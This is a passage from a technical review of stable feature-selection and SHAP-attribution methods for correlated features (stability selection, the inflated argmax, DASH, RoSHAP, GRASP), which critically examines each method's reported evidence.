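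Faletto and Bien also applied the method to 1,058 plants of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, using 1,000 genetic variants to predict flowering time. Neighbouring variants are often highly correlated, and an algorithm grouped them. In each of 100 repetitions, they used 423 plants to select variants, another 423 to fit the model and 212 to test it. Averaging weighted by votes gave the most accurate model. At model sizes of 20 to 35, where prediction was best, the two averaging versions were also the most stable. The selection groups in any two repetitions share about 169 plants, so the stability scores are probably higher than independent samples would give. Faletto and Bien conclude that in practice sparsity worsens both prediction and stability.

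Clustering also has to suit the data, and many datasets have no clear groups. Zhang and colleagues show a case with more complex correlations in which pooling votes by cluster only partly separates relevant features from noise.

### Several models instead of one

Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed clusters by comparing what sets of features can predict. Their method, feature subspace stability selection, also runs a selection method on many subsamples. It represents each selected set by its subspace, which contains all the predictions a linear model could make from those features. A feature is stable if it lies close to most of these subspaces. If height and thigh-bone length have a correlation of 0.99, and half the subsamples select height while the other half select thigh-bone length, height scores 1 on the first half and 0.98, the squared correlation, on the second. Its stability is the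 average, 0.99, whereas ordinary stability selection would give it 0.5.

Thigh-bone length also gets 0.99, but a model with both features would be redundant. The method therefore builds sets step by step, requiring each whole set to stay close to most of the subspaces, and returns several models. It also lists substitutes, which are features that an analyst can swap without changing the part of the outcome that the model captures. Three groups of five interchangeable features would give 125 equivalent models, and three lists of substitutes convey the same information in a form that is easier to read.

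Zhang and colleagues bound the false-positive error of every model the method returns, with a bound that depends on how good the underlying selection method is. Their main analysis assumes that the features fall into highly correlated clusters, with extensions to more complex structures. Under further assumptions about the underlying method, their method recovers all the equivalent sets, each with one feature from every relevant cluster and none from the others. In several simulations, it had the lowest prediction error and false-positive error of the stability-selection variants they compared, and the most consistent sets across runs. On real gene data, it predicted about as well as the others or better, but it selected more genes. Its error measure barely penalizes choosing an irrelevant near-copy of a relevant feature. This suits prediction, but a biologist looking for the gene that causes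 a disease would want a stricter measure.

Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, return several models only when the choice is close. They run any selection method on many random subsets of the data, called bags, and record the share of bags that choose each complete model. The usual rule returns only the model with the largest share. Their rule, the inflated argmax, also returns any model that would lead by a small margin if the shares shifted slightly. A tolerance ε sets both the margin and the size of the shift. If two models are far ahead of the rest, the rule returns both when their shares differ by less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$.

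Their definition of stability is modest. They remove one training example at a time and count how often the new set of models has nothing in common with the original set. For $n$ examples, $B$ bags of $K$ examples each, drawn without replacement, and a very large number of candidate models, the share of such removals is at most

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{K}{(n-1)(n-K)}+\frac{16e^2}{B}\right)$$

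This holds for any selection method and any dataset, however the data arose. The theorem on sparse algorithms does not rule this out, because it concerns the loss of a single model, and this procedure may return several.

Under this guarantee, however, the rule returns a single model only when that model has a large lead. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 bags of 500, keeping δ to 5% requires ε of about 0.51. The rule then returns both leading models unless one is ahead by at least 36 percentage points. With unlimited bags, the required lead would still be 10 points.

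In their test on real data, Adrian and colleagues looked for connections among 11 proteins measured in 759 cells. The underlying method was the graphical lasso, which uses the lasso penalty to find a sparse network. The table shows how often the answer after removing one cell had no network in common with the original answer.

| Method | Removals with nothing in common | Networks returned, on average |
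|---|---|---|
| Graphical lasso, fitted once | 45.3% | 1 |
| Most common network across bags | 11.2% | 1 |
| Connections found in at least half of the bags | 1.3% | 1 |
| Two most common networks | 0.8% | 2 |
| Inflated argmax | 0.8% | 1.58 |

Most of the improvement came from bagging. Keeping the connections found in at least half of the bags, which is essentially stability selection, gave a single network and failed for about 10 of the 759 cells, compared with 6 for the inflated argmax.

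The theorem doesn't explain these results, because with the settings used here (ε = 0.02, bags of 700 cells and 10,000 bags) the formula gives a δ of about 69, and a share can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a δ of 5% would require an ε of about 0.74. The two most common networks had only 9.3% and 8.5% of the votes, so with an ε that large the rule would return every possible network, including those that no bag had chosen, which would be perfectly stable but useless.

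The inflated argmax is more attractive when a few models dominate. Adrian and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on two features, one with one near-copy and the other with two, so six pairs of features predict it about equally well. Stability selection with a low threshold would report all five features as one model. Ideally, a method would return the six pairs, which an analyst can summarise as "1 or 2, together with 3, 4 or 5". Adrian and colleagues simulated this case 200 times with 20 features and correlations of 0.99 between near-copies. Their accuracy score divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of models returned, so a method that always returned exactly the six pairs would score 0.17. At the settings where they compared the methods, each scored about 0.18.

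### Averaging SHAP scores over retrained models

DASH applies averaging to feature attribution. Its simplest version trains $M$ models independently and averages each feature's absolute SHAP score over them. This changes the explanation but not the deployed model.

Caraker and colleagues build a longer procedure around this step in their paper on first-mover bias. They train 200 boosted models with random settings, letting each tree see only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. They discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, choose up to 30 of the rest that differ most in how they use the features, and average those models' SHAP scores. The table gives the average rank correlation between the overall feature rankings from 50 repetitions. Seed averaging uses 30 models that differ only in their random seeds.

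| Data | One tuned model | Seed averaging | Full DASH procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging over seeds alone provides most of the gain. On the linear data it provides all of it, and it also gave more stable lists of the top five features, with an overlap between runs of 0.92 compared with 0.86 for the full procedure, although the difference was not statistically significant. The full procedure's other steps helped on the breast-cancer data and on nonlinear data with strong correlation. Choosing varied models was not always worthwhile, since averaging the most accurate models scored 0.976 on the superconductor data.

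Caraker and colleagues also report that DASH's scores are more accurate, but they define the correct answer as equal credit for every member of a group. They acknowledge that this favours a method designed to share credit equally.

All the repetitions on the real datasets used the same split of the data, so the table shows only how much averaging reduces the effect of the model's settings and seed. Averaging over models can't remove the effect of the data sample. In the simulation that combined seven data samples with seven model seeds, DASH cut the model's share of the variation in importance scores from 41% to 16%, and the data sample then accounted for 74%. A biologist may still get a different top gene from another group of patients, even after averaging over a thousand retrained models.

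### How many models are enough

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues advise averaging at least 25 models, which they say reduces the flip rate to below 1%. They report this result for correlated features in simulated data, but the accompanying chart plots how much the scores vary, not how often their order flips. A table elsewhere in the paper gives a flip rate of 3.7% at 25 models and ρ = 0.9, which is much lower than the 18.7% for a single model but still above 1%.

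Real data can be much harder. Caraker and colleagues measured the flip rate between worst perimeter and worst area, the least stable pair in the breast-cancer data, for averages of different numbers of models. The last column shows how often two independent averages should disagree, given the pair's gap of about 0.15 standard deviations and a normal approximation.

| Models averaged | Measured flip rate | Expected for independent averages |
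|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 45% | 43% |
| 25 | 30% | 35% |
| 50 | 0% | 25% |
| 120 | not measured | 10% |

The zero disagreement between averages of 50 models is an artefact, because Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models in total. Every average of 50 therefore used the same models and had to give the same order. The averages of 25 shared about half their models, so they agreed more often than independent averages would. By the paper's formula, it takes about 120 models to reduce the chance of the wrong order to 5%, and two independent averages of that size would still disagree about 10% of the time.

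They treat the order at 50 models, which ranks worst perimeter first, as the true one. But a gap of 0.15 standard deviations estimated from 50 models is only about 1.1 standard errors. Their own test requires 1.96 before an analyst may rank a pair, so by that test the two features should be reported as tied.

DASH avoids the ranking theorem by leaving some pairs of features unordered. It has to do this because averaging can't order two features that are equally important. The difference between their averages shrinks as $M$ grows, but it is just as likely to be positive as negative, so ranking them by their averages gives a random order at any $M$. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend training five models, testing each correlated pair, training more models for the pairs that remain unclear, and reporting any that still fail as tied. They estimate that this takes about 12 models on average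 instead of 25. They also offer a quick check that needs only one model, based on how often the trees split on each feature. On the breast-cancer data it flagged 49 pairs, 46 of them truly unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs.

An average over models also describes none of them exactly. If the model that rejected a loan applicant used only income, an average that splits importance between income and the debt-to-income ratio gives the applicant the wrong explanation. For someone debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's scores with a warning beside the average.

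### RoSHAP

The average isn't the only way to summarise many SHAP scores. Xiang and colleagues resample the data with the bootstrap, refit the model each time and compute SHAP scores on the examples left out of that sample, so their method covers changes in the data as well as in the model. For each feature they add up the absolute scores and combine three summaries across the refits:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

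Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which feature $j$ scores zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero scores and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its scores. A feature ranks high if its scores are usually non-zero, large and similar across refits.

In the simulation where a single model's SHAP scores put only four of the ten relevant features in the top 12, RoSHAP put eight there with either 10 or 1,000 refits. The weakest relevant features remained hard to find, with the lowest one ranked 317th after 10 refits and 85th after 1,000.

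These features were at most weakly correlated, so the simulation doesn't show how RoSHAP treats near-copies, but its formula suggests that it may rank them too low. Suppose a feature scores about 10 in every refit, with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a RoSHAP of 50. If we add an exact copy and each refit uses one of the two at random, each copy scores zero half the time. Its standard deviation rises to about 5.2, and its RoSHAP falls to about 9.6. An unrelated feature with half the effect, scoring 5 with a standard deviation of 1, gets 25 and outranks both. Real boosted trees usually split the credit less sharply, but the effect is in the same direction. Because RoSHAP rewards the stability of each feature separately, it can bring back the vote splitting that clusters were meant to prevent.

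### GRASP

Some newer methods are meant to produce short lists that are also stable. One from medicine, GRASP (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026), trains a boosted model, computes SHAP scores and averages them within groups of features. It then fits a logistic regression whose penalty keeps or drops each group as a whole, with a smaller penalty for groups that have higher SHAP scores. The Stable Lasso also takes its penalty weights from an initial analysis of the data.

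Luo and colleagues tested GRASP on a US health survey, using 76 variables (86 after encoding) to predict death. GRASP kept 23 features on average, with a stability of 0.593. The lasso kept 44, with a stability of 0.382, and selecting every feature with an above-median SHAP score kept 43, with a stability of 0.398. Logistic regressions on the three selections were all 78% to 79% accurate.

The stability score compares the sets selected in five folds of one dataset. If each run used four of the five folds, as is usual in cross-validation, any two runs shared three quarters of their people. Haury and colleagues found in gene data that this much overlap makes selection look more repeatable than it is. The score is adjusted for chance agreement, but it counts near-copies of a feature as different features. Luo and colleagues also validated the selected features on a British dataset, but this tested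 how well the features predict, not whether GRASP would select the same ones there.

The data were probably not a hard test of how the methods handle correlation either. The features that each method selected had an average correlation of 0.06 to 0.08, far below the 0.99 at which the lasso switches between near-copies. An average can hide a few strongly correlated pairs. Luo and colleagues do report collinearity among the features that the lasso and the SHAP rule kept, but they don't measure stability for those features separately.

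The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of GRASP's advantage. Luo and colleagues tuned the lasso by cross-validation, which tends to select extra features, and their SHAP rule uses the median as its cutoff, which is likely to separate features with nearly equal scores. Nogueira and colleagues greatly improved the stability of an elastic net just by considering stability when choosing λ. A lasso with a heavier penalty, limited to the same 23 features, would have been a fairer comparison.
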